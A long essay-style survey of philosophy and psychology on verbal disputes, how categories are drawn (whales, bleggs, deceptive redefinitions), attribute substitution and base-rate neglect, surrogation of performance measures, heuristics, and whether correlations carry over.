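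The rough test of whether one disagreement is part of another works poorly for arguments with several parts. Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, gives the example of Hanna and Muriel, who disagree about whether John has a car. They might agree that he no longer has his Toyota and still disagree, because Muriel thinks he has just bought a BMW. The Toyota can be part of their disagreement, but it fails the test because agreeing about it doesn't settle whether John has a car. Vermeulen would drop the requirement that agreeing on the part must bring agreement on the whole. Similarly, the husband and the doctor might agree that Sandy's weight is partly genetic without agreeing about blame.

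### When the word itself matters

Chalmers makes an exception for laws, contracts and promises, where the word itself matters. If Sandy's insurance policy paid only for the treatment of "diseases", she couldn't set the word aside, and neither can the atheist organisation that may owe tax. In one of Chalmers's examples, a Monty Python sketch, a man pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument, and the two men disagree about that.

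Politically charged words are another exception. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture" and show that two people agree about what happened in an interrogation. But if a community comes to call the interrogation torture, its members may judge it much more harshly. So what the word ought to cover is a practical question, and people don't answer it by avoiding the word for one conversation.

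Vermeulen illustrates this with "terrorism". Suppose one philosopher uses the word only for political violence against non-combatants, while another also counts some attacks on soldiers. They disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. If they stop using the word, they may find that they agree about every actual attack. But everyone else will keep using it, and the next two people to join the debate can have the same misunderstanding. Vermeulen thinks the participants need to decide what the word should mean, based on what they want to use it for.

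A dispute can be verbal even when the question is not trivial. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, distinguishes talking past each other from arguing about a trivial question. On an account that Knoll adapts from the philosopher Ted Sider, a question is trivial if it contains a word with two equally good meanings that lead to opposite answers. "Is the pope a bachelor?" is trivial in this sense, because the pope is an unmarried man but isn't eligible to marry. Guido and Fozzy were talking past each other because they meant different things by "billion", but the question of how many people are on earth is not trivial. They should clear up what "billion" means and then, if they care about the answer, look up the population.

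### When there are no other words left

The campers found nothing left to disagree about after they stopped using "go round". Chalmers warns that people can also fail to find a disagreement because they have no other words to express it. He imagines a language whose only descriptive word is "tall". Its speakers might really disagree about someone's height, but they couldn't state the disagreement without that word.

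Chalmers thinks something similar happens with a few words in English, despite its much larger vocabulary. Two people may agree on every non-moral fact about an action and disagree about whether it is right. If they give up "right", they can ask whether one ought to do it, but "ought" means almost the same thing. If they give up every moral word, they can no longer say what they disagree about. Chalmers doesn't conclude that the dispute is verbal. He calls a concept "bedrock" when it is so basic that nobody can restate disputes about it in more basic terms. The disagreement about whether Sandy deserves blame may end in such a concept.

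Chalmers thinks people can rarely use this defence. If two people agree on everything they can say about a vehicle without using "car" or a similar word, but still disagree about whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word. But he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock, and his list isn't fixed. *Verbal Disputes* lists concepts of space and time as candidates, while in the slides he puts a question mark after them and answers no.

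His hard case is a disagreement between two people about whether mice are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a mouse. If they give up the word "conscious", they can ask whether mice have experiences, but that is the same question. They might agree on everything else about the mouse, including its brain and behaviour, and still disagree on this.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought such a disagreement would be empty. In Chalmers's summary, Dennett held that no real question about consciousness remains once we know about functions such as telling things apart, reporting on them in words and thinking about one's own thoughts. Chalmers, however, believes that two people could know all this about a creature and one of them could still be wrong about whether it has experiences.

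The palladium egg suggested a simple rule: if no observation would settle a question, people only have to choose how to use the word. Dennett can accept that rule for consciousness, but Chalmers can't, because he thinks a list of everything an observer could record about the mouse might leave out whether it is conscious. The method can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about whether the list is complete.

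*Against asking if AIs are conscious* defends a third position, that the question makes sense for humans but not for very different minds. It argues that humans developed the concept of consciousness to reason about one another. We each know something about our own mind from the inside, and we understand other people by assuming they are like us and adjusting for the differences. This works because human minds are so similar. It may work to some extent for bats, whose brains share much of their evolutionary history with ours. But we have little reason to trust the starting assumption that a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is like us.

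The essay compares this to a people who have legs but no arms, and whose word for their legs could be translated as either "leg" or "limb". When they meet humans, they wonder whether the word applies to arms. They could learn everything about arms without finding the answer, because nothing in their past use of the word settles it.

The essay's author added in the comments that the argument would hold even if human thought came with some non-physical phenomenon, because our concepts fit the form that phenomenon takes in humans. A language model might have something related, and there might be no fact about whether "consciousness" is the right word for it. One reader objected that people who ask whether an AI is conscious often simply want to know whether it has any subjective experience at all, whatever that experience is like.

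The essay's argument is persuasive if the AI's inner life would be related to ours as an arm is to a leg, but less persuasive to someone who thinks that there either is some experience or there isn't. The essay also points out that a fertilised egg becomes an adult with no moment at which consciousness appears, so there must be unclear cases in between. But a blurred boundary can have clear cases on either side, as with tall and short people. The comparison with limbs therefore seems to assume what the objector denies, that "conscious" is a word for a cluster of features, like "disease" or "blegg".

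On either view, the essay is right that if someone announced that an AI was conscious, many people would assume it also had the other features that go with consciousness in humans. This is the same kind of hidden inference as expecting the next egg from the barrel to be blue. Asking about each feature separately would avoid it, but the author admits not knowing which questions about such unfamiliar minds would be the right ones.

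The essay similarly holds that the question of whether an AI matters morally has no answer for us to discover. This claim relies on the view that there are no objective moral truths, which several readers disputed. As with Alexander's answer about blame, someone who rejects the moral theory has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Cohnitz objects more generally that philosophers can appeal to bedrock concepts too easily. They mostly argue about fundamental things, so they can nearly always say that their key term is too basic to rephrase. He discusses an example that Chalmers used elsewhere, in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a table. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they treat the pair as a further object. They could try to settle the dispute by saying that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But a human might still insist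 that the third m-object doesn't really exist, and a Martian that it does.

If the two species have different basic concepts of existence, neither can restate the dispute in other words, so the method of elimination would count it as a real disagreement. Cohnitz thinks they would still be talking past each other, and calls this a "deep conceptual disagreement". The two people arguing about the mouse may also have different basic concepts of experience, or they may share one and disagree about mice. Their conversation could sound the same either way. Cohnitz grants that his distinction doesn't show which disputes are deep conceptual disagreements, and that finding out would take other evidence.

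Cohnitz also objects to Chalmers's definition of a broadly verbal dispute, because it works best if speakers always have beliefs, at least unspoken ones, about what their words mean. Young children use many words competently before they can make judgements about words. Chalmers anticipates some of this worry and offers a looser version, in which a dispute is verbal if the parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word. Cohnitz considers this version closer to the truth.

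### Earlier versions of the idea

People have argued about who deserves credit for these techniques. Reason calls the method of elimination nearly identical to Yudkowsky's taboo and notes that Chalmers published it several years later. But Chalmers had used it in talks before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He mentions a 2005 conference talk, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", which applied the method to the claim that everything is physical, and he thanks audiences at talks between 2005 and 2007. Vermeulen also finds the rough idea in a 2007 paper by the philosopher Alan Sidelle. Neither *Taboo Your Words* nor *Verbal Disputes* mentions the other.

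James came a century before both Yudkowsky and Chalmers. Reason even says that nearly everything in *Verbal Disputes* extends James's position, and that critics who fault Yudkowsky for following the pragmatists should fault Chalmers too. This seems too strong. In the squirrel example, James separates two meanings that he can state clearly. He doesn't explain there what to do when nobody can define the word, or when people run out of other words, and much of Chalmers's paper is about those cases.

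The idea behind *Disguised Queries*, that most category words stand for loose clusters of features, also has a long history. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) compares games to the members of a family, who resemble one another in various ways without all sharing any one feature. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, according to which people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others, as a sparrow is a more typical bird than an ostrich. Alexander uses cancer as a typical disease in the same way. According to Reason, many philosophers still kept looking for exact definitions, and Yudkowsky's contribution was practical techniques for people who had given up looking.

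In 2020 Reason offered rewards for finding clear precedents for Yudkowsky's and Alexander's ideas, but admits that the resulting paper doesn't settle how original the ideas were. This is hard to judge, partly because Yudkowsky openly credits several predecessors, including Alfred Korzybski, who popularised the saying that the map is not the territory, and partly because people disagree about when an extension of an old idea counts as a new one. Reason also interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who had read LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, as a graduate student. Livengood remembered it as close to what philosophers were already doing, somewhere between "high-level amateur" and "low-level professional" work.

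## May a category be drawn to suit a purpose?

If the answer to "is it a blegg?" depends on what the worker is about to do, people may seem free to draw categories however they like. Scott Alexander came close to this view in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), a Slate Star Codex blog post. He argues that a category boundary can serve people's goals well or badly, but can't be factually wrong.

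Alexander imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a fish, because whales have tiny hairs and their genes are closer to a cow's than to a herring's. Solomon's Hebrew has the word *dag* for finned creatures that swim in the sea and *behemah* for legged creatures that walk on land. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and employs sailors, while the Ministry of Behemah is inland and employs hunters on horseback. For this decision a whale is a *dag*, and Solomon could accept all of the genetics and still have no reason to use the word differently.

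Solomon can't change the facts about whales, and he would be wrong to say that they are as closely related to herring as salmon are. But biologists settle unclear cases by ancestry because they care about ancestry, and he could settle them by habitat instead.

Alexander compares categories to national borders. Someone dividing land between Israel and Palestine could cut it in half with a straight line, which would be a terrible choice but not a false one. People also draw borders for sentimental reasons. In 2014 Turkey still held a tiny plot about twenty miles inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks.

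Alexander wrote the essay just after admitting a suicidal transgender man to the mental hospital where he worked. Some people have only some of the features that usually go with being a man or a woman. Those with androgen insensitivity syndrome, for example, can have a Y chromosome and a body that looks entirely female, and Alexander expects most people would call them women. So chromosomes don't settle every case, even for people who think they do. Alexander would go by how people identify. He argues that a category can be adjusted to save a life, just as Turkey's border can be adjusted to honour a tomb.

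The argument is strongest for cases like the palladium egg, where people agree on every feature and only have to choose a label. The label can still affect what they do next, so it seems sensible to choose the one with the best results.

Alexander later added a note saying that people should still worry about how they define words. A bad definition can cause confusion or help someone mislead others, and the facts usually leave only a few plausible definitions.

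### What ancestry predicts about a dolphin

Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, has argued against the essay for years. In *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Davis recalls that people often linked to the essay when arguments about transgender people turned to the word "woman". *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* describes Davis's *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) as a "stealth reply" to Alexander that dealt with the philosophy and left out the politics.

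Davis mainly argues that using a category means making predictions, and that some categories lead to better predictions than others. Someone who hears that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But about 97% of known fish species lay eggs, so someone who thinks of dolphins as typical fish will wrongly expect them to lay eggs. Grouping dolphins with horses and squirrels avoids this mistake.

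In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis (2021) grants that ancient sailors had a good reason to group dolphins with fish, because the two are alike in some ways. But dolphins have more in common with other mammals. Davis attributes this to DNA, which helps cause all of an animal's other features. Shared ancestry therefore accounts for a dolphin's warm blood, its eyelids and the milk it feeds its young, while living in water mainly accounts for features that help an animal live in water. Ancestry also supports predictions about features that nobody had in mind when they formed the category. For example, Davis doesn't know how many bones a dolphin has, but is confident that nearly all members of a given dolphin species have the same number.

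People noticed these similarities long before they knew about evolution. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* points out that Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BCE.

However, *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes an argument from Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that defining "fish" strictly by ancestry would make all mammals fish, because mammals descend from fish. Davis replies that a useful category needn't include every descendant. Land animals changed so much that it makes sense to have a word for their relatives that stayed in the water. Dolphins returned to the water but kept many features their ancestors had developed on land.

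In a comment on Davis's essay, Alexander asked whether Davis would still insist on grouping whales by ancestry if, after another billion years in the sea, they resembled fish in 99% of ways and mammals in only 1%. Davis said no. Alexander then asked whether there might be a long period in between when people could classify whales however they wanted, based on what was useful to them, and whether we might be in it now. Davis answered that people should use whichever category gives better predictions and decisions in their situation, but refused to call this "however you want", because people can be wrong about which category that is.

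The disagreement about whales is therefore small. Davis also agreed with a reader who said that cooks can reasonably put tomatoes with vegetables while botanists put them with fruit. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* notes that the Oxford English Dictionary records a popular use of "fish" for any animal that lives only in water. Solomon can use the word in that sense, as long as he doesn't infer from it that whales lay eggs.

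### Choosing what to predict

Davis's second main essay, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), uses a numerical example to separate the choice of what to predict from the choice of a category. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely. They can learn either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower or upper half. Either answer rules out four of the eight numbers. Davis compares the two options by squared error, which is the gap between the guess and the true number, multiplied by itself.

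| What the guesser learns | Best guess | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Odd or even | 4 if odd, 5 if even | 5 |
| Lower or upper half | 2.5 if lower, 6.5 if upper | 1.25 |

Learning that the number is odd hardly helps, because it could still be anything from 1 to 7. But suppose these are house numbers on a street with odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. Someone who wants to know how far to walk should ask which half the number is in, while someone deciding which side to park on should ask whether it is odd. Their purpose determines whether distance or side matters, but the layout of the street determines which category is the better guide to it, regardless of which category they prefer.

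"Poison" works the same way. A chemist with no interest in human health would have little reason to group cyanide with hemlock. We group them because both can kill us, so the category depends on what we value. But whether a particular pill belongs in it depends on what the pill does to people. Davis contrasts drawing the category this way with refusing to call a pill poison because its manufacturer might sue. Similarly, a political map can leave out all mountains because its users don't need them, but leaving Everest off a map of mountains because your sister died there makes the map less useful for its purpose.

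In another of Davis's examples, the engineer who programs the sorting machine at Yudkowsky's factory secretly owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays $2 for each object that the machine labels a blegg and $1 for each rube. The engineer earns more by stretching "blegg" to cover a few rubes. The new category suits the engineer's purpose, but only because everyone else still expects a blegg to contain vanadium. Davis calls this deception. Advice to draw a category to suit a purpose is therefore incomplete until someone says whose purpose it is.

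Changing a category for a kinder reason can do similar damage. Suppose that 100 of 300 jobs are well paid and come with the title "vice president", while the other 200 are badly paid and have modest titles. To please their staff, employers then give the grand title to 100 of the badly paid workers, so that only half of the vice presidents are well paid. Davis measures the loss of information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The information that a title gives about pay falls from 0.92 bits to 0.25.

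### When everyone knows the rule

A category can also be useful to people who know exactly how it was drawn. One reader asked Davis how an unusual category could be deceptive if its user was honest about the boundaries.

In an example from Davis's essay, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version, the seller is lying, in a market where buyers expect a third of supposed gold bars to be silver. In the other, the seller uses "gold" to mean all gold bars plus silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. Either way, the buyer has the same receipt and the same expectations. Davis concludes that redrawing the category is equivalent to lying a fixed share of the time.

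That is true for a buyer who can see only the receipt, but seeing the serial numbers can help. If the seller is following the odd-number rule, a "gold" bar with an even number is certainly gold, but if the seller is lying at random, the serial number doesn't help. Another reader similarly argued that if a friend starts using "book" for both books and vegan chocolate bars, we still have a decent idea of what they mean, but we don't if they also use it for a few random objects they haven't named.

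Davis asks the first reader a question in reply. If a known rule stops a strange category from being deceptive, does a known rate of lying stop lies from being deceptive? Most of us would say it doesn't, because the liar still breaks the shared rules for what words mean. A seller who announces a rule and follows it doesn't break them, but we would still want to know why that seller insists on the word "gold". Davis suspects that people usually redefine a familiar word to benefit from what it already means to others.

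People may have a more innocent reason to use a word broadly. A reader imagined a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fireplace. If most customers were equally happy with the device or a real fireplace, they could ask an architect for "a fireplace" and get whichever was cheaper. Nobody would be fooled, and the broad word would save time. Davis accepts this if customers care about the experience of a fireplace, but not if people stretch the word because the head of the company that makes the device is a friend who would otherwise be sad. The reader asked why the friend's happiness couldn't matter to them too. Davis answered that the friend presumably wants to make something people want, and changing the word won't achieve that. The reader replied that this depends on the friend, who might be happy for people to buy the device out of sympathy.

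### Words that coordinate people

Davis thinks the comparison with national borders is misleading. When the United States bought Alaska from Russia, the territory got a new government. But a rube relabeled as a blegg still contains no vanadium, and the machine that extracts vanadium will wear out its drill for nothing.

But some words are more like borders. Solomon's question about whales was partly about which officials should be in charge. The same is true of words in laws. In *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007), the historian D. Graham Burnett discusses an early nineteenth-century trial over whether a whale was legally a fish. Several readers told Davis that an account of categories as predictions leaves out this use of words.

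Davis had already dealt with part of the objection, with the example of the age of legal adulthood. A society may want to give the vote to people mature enough to use it. Its members can't agree on how to measure maturity, but they can agree on someone's age, so they use age as a proxy. The best category for people who have to agree may therefore predict less well than the one a single, fully informed person would choose.

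This answer works for adulthood because maturity exists whether or not there is a law about it. It works less well for money or marriage. One reader argued that marriages did not exist until people created the institution. Once a law defines who counts as married, predictions based on that definition come true because officials and banks act on it. Davis recognises that categories can change what they describe, but was not yet sure how to explain such cases when writing in late 2020.

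### Feelings as a reason to move a boundary

Alexander and Davis still disagree about whether a word's effect on people's feelings or behaviour is a good reason to change what it covers. Davis argues that people are usually unhappy about something in the world, which a new definition doesn't change. If someone redefines "funny" to include their own jokes, their audience still won't laugh, and they may be less likely to practise.

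The way other people speak may be part of the problem for Alexander's patient, and if so, changing it changes something real. Alexander also describes a woman who kept driving home from work to check that she had switched off her hair dryer. No treatment had helped until a psychiatrist suggested taking the hair dryer with her. Some of his colleagues thought this was scandalous, but Alexander thought the psychiatrist deserved a medal because it worked. Whether a change of words works in the same way depends on what the person wants, which doctors can learn by asking and by seeing whether the patient gets better.

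The patient and the doctor both know the medical facts, so neither misleads the other by using the word "man". A stranger who hears the word may infer more from it, and Alexander and Davis give similar advice for this case. Alexander supports separate terms for sex and gender. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis accepts that "woman" can have a sense that includes trans women, just as "water" sometimes includes ice, provided that people can say which sense they mean. Davis thinks many people resist this clarification when the subject is gender. A reader suggested that "trans women are women" may instead be a statement of values, meaning that a community treats trans women like other women in most circumstances. On that reading, the statement would be misleading only if the community didn't treat them that way.

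Davis allows that other goals may sometimes outweigh accuracy. Some campaigners might want "meat" to include even poor plant-based substitutes, in the hope that people would eat fewer animals. Davis says this might be right if it prevented enough suffering. But someone who ordered a burger would be less sure of what they would get. On Alexander's view, the suffering prevented is a reason to draw the boundary there, while for Davis it is a reason to accept a worse boundary. Both would have to weigh the suffering prevented against the diner's uncertainty, but Davis's description makes that uncertainty harder to overlook.

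## Answering an easier question without noticing

Suppose someone asks us what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few of us know the figure, but we may easily think of two or three couples who split up quickly, and so give a high number. We understood the question and would say we had answered it, but our answer reflects how easily we thought of examples, which depends on who our friends are and how dramatic their break-ups were.

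In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) uses this example to explain attribute substitution, in which people judge an easier attribute than the one they were asked about without noticing the switch. He and Shane Frederick had set out the idea in a chapter published the same year. They propose that people substitute when the target attribute is hard to assess, a related attribute comes readily to mind, and they don't catch and correct the switch on reflection.

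Reflection often fails to correct a wrong first answer. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer.

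In attribute substitution, the asker names the question that matters, but the person answering it answers a different one. This differs from a disguised query, such as the factory worker's question about the purple egg, where the asker hasn't named the question that matters. Giving up a disputed word is unlikely to help with attribute substitution, because nobody in the survey was confused about what "break up" means.

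### Tom W.

In an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, participants read a description of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W. He is intelligent but not very creative, likes order, and has little sympathy for other people. His writing is dull apart from some corny puns and flashes of science-fiction imagination.

One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. A third group, made up of graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told the third group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of dubious validity.

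Because the sketch was nearly worthless as evidence, the third group should have ranked the fields mostly by size, which is the base rate in this problem. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, and resemblance had a correlation of −0.65 with estimated size. The likelihood rankings should therefore have correlated negatively with resemblance, but the correlation was 0.97.

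Even a fairly good sketch wouldn't justify judging Tom more likely to be in library science than in the humanities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the humanities have ten times as many graduate students as library science, and that a sketch like Tom's fits library science students three times as often as humanities students. Tom would still be more than three times as likely to be in the humanities as in library science.

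The 0.97 correlation is based on group averages for only nine fields, so we can't conclude from it that every participant ignored the fields' sizes. But larger fields tended to rank lower on resemblance, so if most participants had made even a moderate allowance for size, the correlation should have been clearly lower.

Perhaps the participants took "likely" to mean something like "similar". Kahneman thinks this improbable, because educated people know that the two words have different meanings. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, suggests instead that people neglect base rates because they assume an experimenter wouldn't give them information unless they were supposed to use it. That could explain why the psychology students gave the sketch some weight despite the warning, but it explains less well why they gave so little weight to the sizes of the fields.

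A related experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and then ranked eight descriptions of her present life. "Bank teller and active in the feminist movement" was placed above "bank teller" by 85% of participants when they ranked by resemblance and by 89% when they ranked by probability. That order is reasonable for resemblance but can't be right for probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

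Some critics blamed the wording, since "and" can be ambiguous. Cheng, Fong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, then repeated the experiment with 1,032 participants, comparing "and" with the clearer "and are". Their results for Linda supported the original explanation.

The Tom W. problem has had less attention. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, planned a replication of problems from the 1973 paper, and reviewers approved the design. In their draft, quoted in reviewers' comments published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, they wrote that they knew of no comprehensive replication of the 1973 paper's seven studies. The evidence from the Linda problem makes the Tom W. result more believable, but the Linda problem tests a rule of logic rather than the use of base rates. Kahneman himself calls one finding from the 1973 paper "fragile".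 In a different problem, people ignored base rates that the researchers had stated outright, but later experiments did not reliably show this.

### Dating and happiness

Tom's field of study is plainly different from his resemblance to a typical student, but the distinction is less clear when the easier attribute is part of the target. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, asked students at the University of Illinois about dating and about how happy they were with life in general. *Priming and communication*, the 1988 article that made the work well known, covers 360 undergraduates, which matches the combined total of the first two experiments in the 1987 report, with 180 students in each.

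The dating question was "how happy are you with your dating?" in the first experiment and how many times a month the student normally went on a date in the second. One group of students answered the general question first. A second group answered the dating question at the bottom of one page and then the general question at the top of the next. A third group answered in the same order, but first read an introduction that presented the two questions as a pair, on areas of life that might matter for well-being. The table gives the correlation between the two answers.

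| Order of the questions | Happiness with dating | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| General question first | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dating question first | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Dating first, introduced as a pair | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The number of dates students went on barely predicted how happy they said they were unless they had just been thinking about dates. Thinking about dates didn't detectably change the average answer, but students who dated often tended to give higher answers and those who dated little tended to give lower ones.

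Kahneman explains this as attribute substitution. The dating question stirs up a feeling about one's love life, and students still have that feeling when they reach the harder question about happiness. But dating is a real part of a student's life, so these students may have given it too much weight rather than answered a wholly different question. A correlation of 0.66 means the number of dates accounts for about 44% (0.66 squared) of the variation in the happiness answers. Kahneman points out that noise in the answers hides some of the relation, so the true share is presumably higher.

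The third group's results suggest that how people interpret the question also matters. Strack and colleagues compare this to a conversation in which a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" We take the second question to be about the children, because we have already answered for the wife. Students who saw the questions as a pair may similarly have taken "life in general" to mean the rest of their life. In a third experiment, 40 students in Mannheim rated both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two ratings correlated at 0.91, but at only 0.59 when an introduction described happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being.

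The second experiment repeats the first with a different measure. A 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and a colleague used question order in the same way with marital satisfaction. Results from larger surveys are less consistent. In one that Strack and colleagues discuss, people reported more general happiness after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. In another, 52.4% of married people called themselves "very happy" when the general question came first, but 38.1% did after a question about their marriage, even though well over half called their marriage very happy.

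Strack and colleagues suggest that people in the second survey left their marriage out of the general answer. Their experiments only partly support this. The joint introduction brought the correlation back down to about where it was when the general question came first, but it didn't reproduce the drop in average happiness that the survey had found. Question order can change what a happiness score measures, but the direction of the change is hard to predict for a new questionnaire.

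### When the score replaces the goal

A firm may adopt a strategy of satisfying its customers and measure this with a survey. It is hard for a manager to judge whether customers are satisfied, but last month's score is on the screen. Surrogation means coming to treat a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to represent.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the tendency to treat a measure as the goal itself "surrogation" and explained it as a form of attribute substitution. In two experiments, managers paid on a single measure of a strategic goal were more likely to do this than managers paid on several. One plausible reason is that several measures sometimes disagree, so managers are reminded that none of them is the goal.

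A second paper by the same researchers, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy. Joining the discussion without a say in the choice may not be enough, according to a summary in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019).

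Akinyele also ran an experiment with 80 online workers who stood in for managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the imaginary firm valued control or flexibility made no detectable difference, though a sample of 80 in four groups could easily be too small to detect a modest one.

Experiments on pay have a weakness here, because a manager whose bonus depends on a score has a reason to raise it even if they never confuse it with the goal. Akinyele gives the example of lecturers who give higher grades near the end of term to get better student evaluations. He counts this as surrogation, but such a lecturer may know that the teaching hasn't improved. That would be a deliberate response to an incentive, and it would need a different remedy.

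*Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that managers treated a measure as if it were the thing it stood for, even when no pay was attached to it. Tying pay to the measure makes the problem worse, but removing the bonus wouldn't eliminate it.

Mental effort also seems to matter. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, researchers recorded brain activity while people read phrases describing measures and phrases describing strategic goals. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the goals. People with greater brain activity and longer response times were less inclined to treat a measure as if it were the goal. This fits the idea that reflection can help people notice the substitution, although people who think longer may also differ from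 others in other ways.

Firms can also change the measures themselves. In an experiment in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation in decisions about new products, but only when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one thing meant giving up another.

### When the easier question is good enough

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this research, argues that simple shortcuts are often accurate as well as quick. His best-known example is the recognition heuristic, in which a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger one.

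This can even make ignorance an advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that recognition picks the larger city 80% of the time when someone has heard of only one, and that their other knowledge picks it 60% of the time when they have heard of both. Ten cities make 45 pairs. Someone who has heard of five of the cities knows exactly one city in 25 pairs, both in 10 and neither in 10, where they have to guess. On average they get this many right:

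25 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.5 = 31

That is 69% of the pairs. Someone who has heard of all ten cities can't use recognition and gets 27 right, or 60%.

The shortcut works here because recognition predicts size better than the other knowledge does. That is plausible for cities, since large ones are in the news more often. Recognition would be a poor guide if the list included small towns that became famous for a plane crash.

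Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1974 that such shortcuts are in general "quite useful", though they sometimes lead to severe errors. One of Kahneman's examples shows when a shortcut works. One urn contains 70% red balls and 30% white, and another has the proportions reversed. Someone draws a sample from one of the urns, and the task is to judge how likely it is that the sample came from the mostly red one.

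If both urns are equally likely at the start, each red ball multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each white ball divides them by 7/3 (treating the urns as large). So only the number of red balls minus the number of white balls matters. People tend to judge by the share of red balls instead.

| Sample | Share of red | Red minus white | Chance of the mostly red urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 0 white | 100% | 3 | 93% |
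| 4 red, 3 white | 57% | 1 | 70% |
| 7 red, 3 white | 70% | 4 | 97% |

Ranking the samples by their share of red balls wrongly puts the first ahead of the third. But among samples of the same size, the one with the larger share always has the larger difference, so the shortcut ranks them correctly. Only someone who knows they are using the shortcut has a reason to check whether the samples are the same size.

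People may fail to correct their answer even when they have the information they need. A blurred outline is a good sign that a mountain is far away, but haze also blurs near mountains and makes them look distant. Observers can see the haze, but Kahneman notes that they mostly don't allow for it.

Gigerenzer also argued in 1991 that researchers can design experiments in which these errors disappear, and took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Kahneman replies that people override an intuitive answer when a rule they accept comes to mind early enough, so the errors should disappear under conditions that bring the rule to mind. For example, he notes that people reason more statistically about games of chance than about personalities, and that they use base rates more when told to think like statisticians.

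How much the errors matter therefore depends partly on how often everyday decisions include such reminders. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay for a dinnerware set in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were intact and 9 broken. People who saw only the smaller set offered $33 on average, while those who saw only the larger set offered $23, apparently because they judged the typical piece rather than the total. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger set. The economist John List found similar results with baseball cards in a real market, so people can make this mistake with their own money.

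## When a proxy predicts an outcome but misjudges a treatment

Doctors, insurers and drug companies often choose a proxy on purpose, unlike people who price a dinnerware set by its typical piece without realising that they are using one. They choose it after checking that it correlates with what they care about, but that check is weaker evidence than it seems, even for someone who only wants to predict.

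### When correlations don't carry over

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C. The correlation between A and C can still be slightly below zero, though most of us would expect it to be positive.

For example, if you roll a red die and a blue die and add the numbers, each number has a correlation of about 0.71 with the total, because a high number on either die makes a high total more likely. But knowing the red number doesn't help you predict the blue one.

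*When is correlation transitive* works out the limits by splitting A and C into a part that goes with B and a part that doesn't. Write a for the correlation between A and B, and b for the correlation between B and C. If we rescale each quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

A = aB + √(1 − a²) × U

C = bB + √(1 − b²) × V

Here U and V are what remains of A and C after taking out B's contribution, also rescaled. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

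correlation of A and C = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of U and V)

The correlation of U and V can be anything from −1 to 1. So the correlation of A and C must lie between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). When a and b are both 0.7, ab is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so the correlation of A and C can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

If a and b are positive, A and C are certain to have a positive correlation only when ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both and cancelling a²b² leaves a simple condition, which *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* also derives:

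a² + b² > 1

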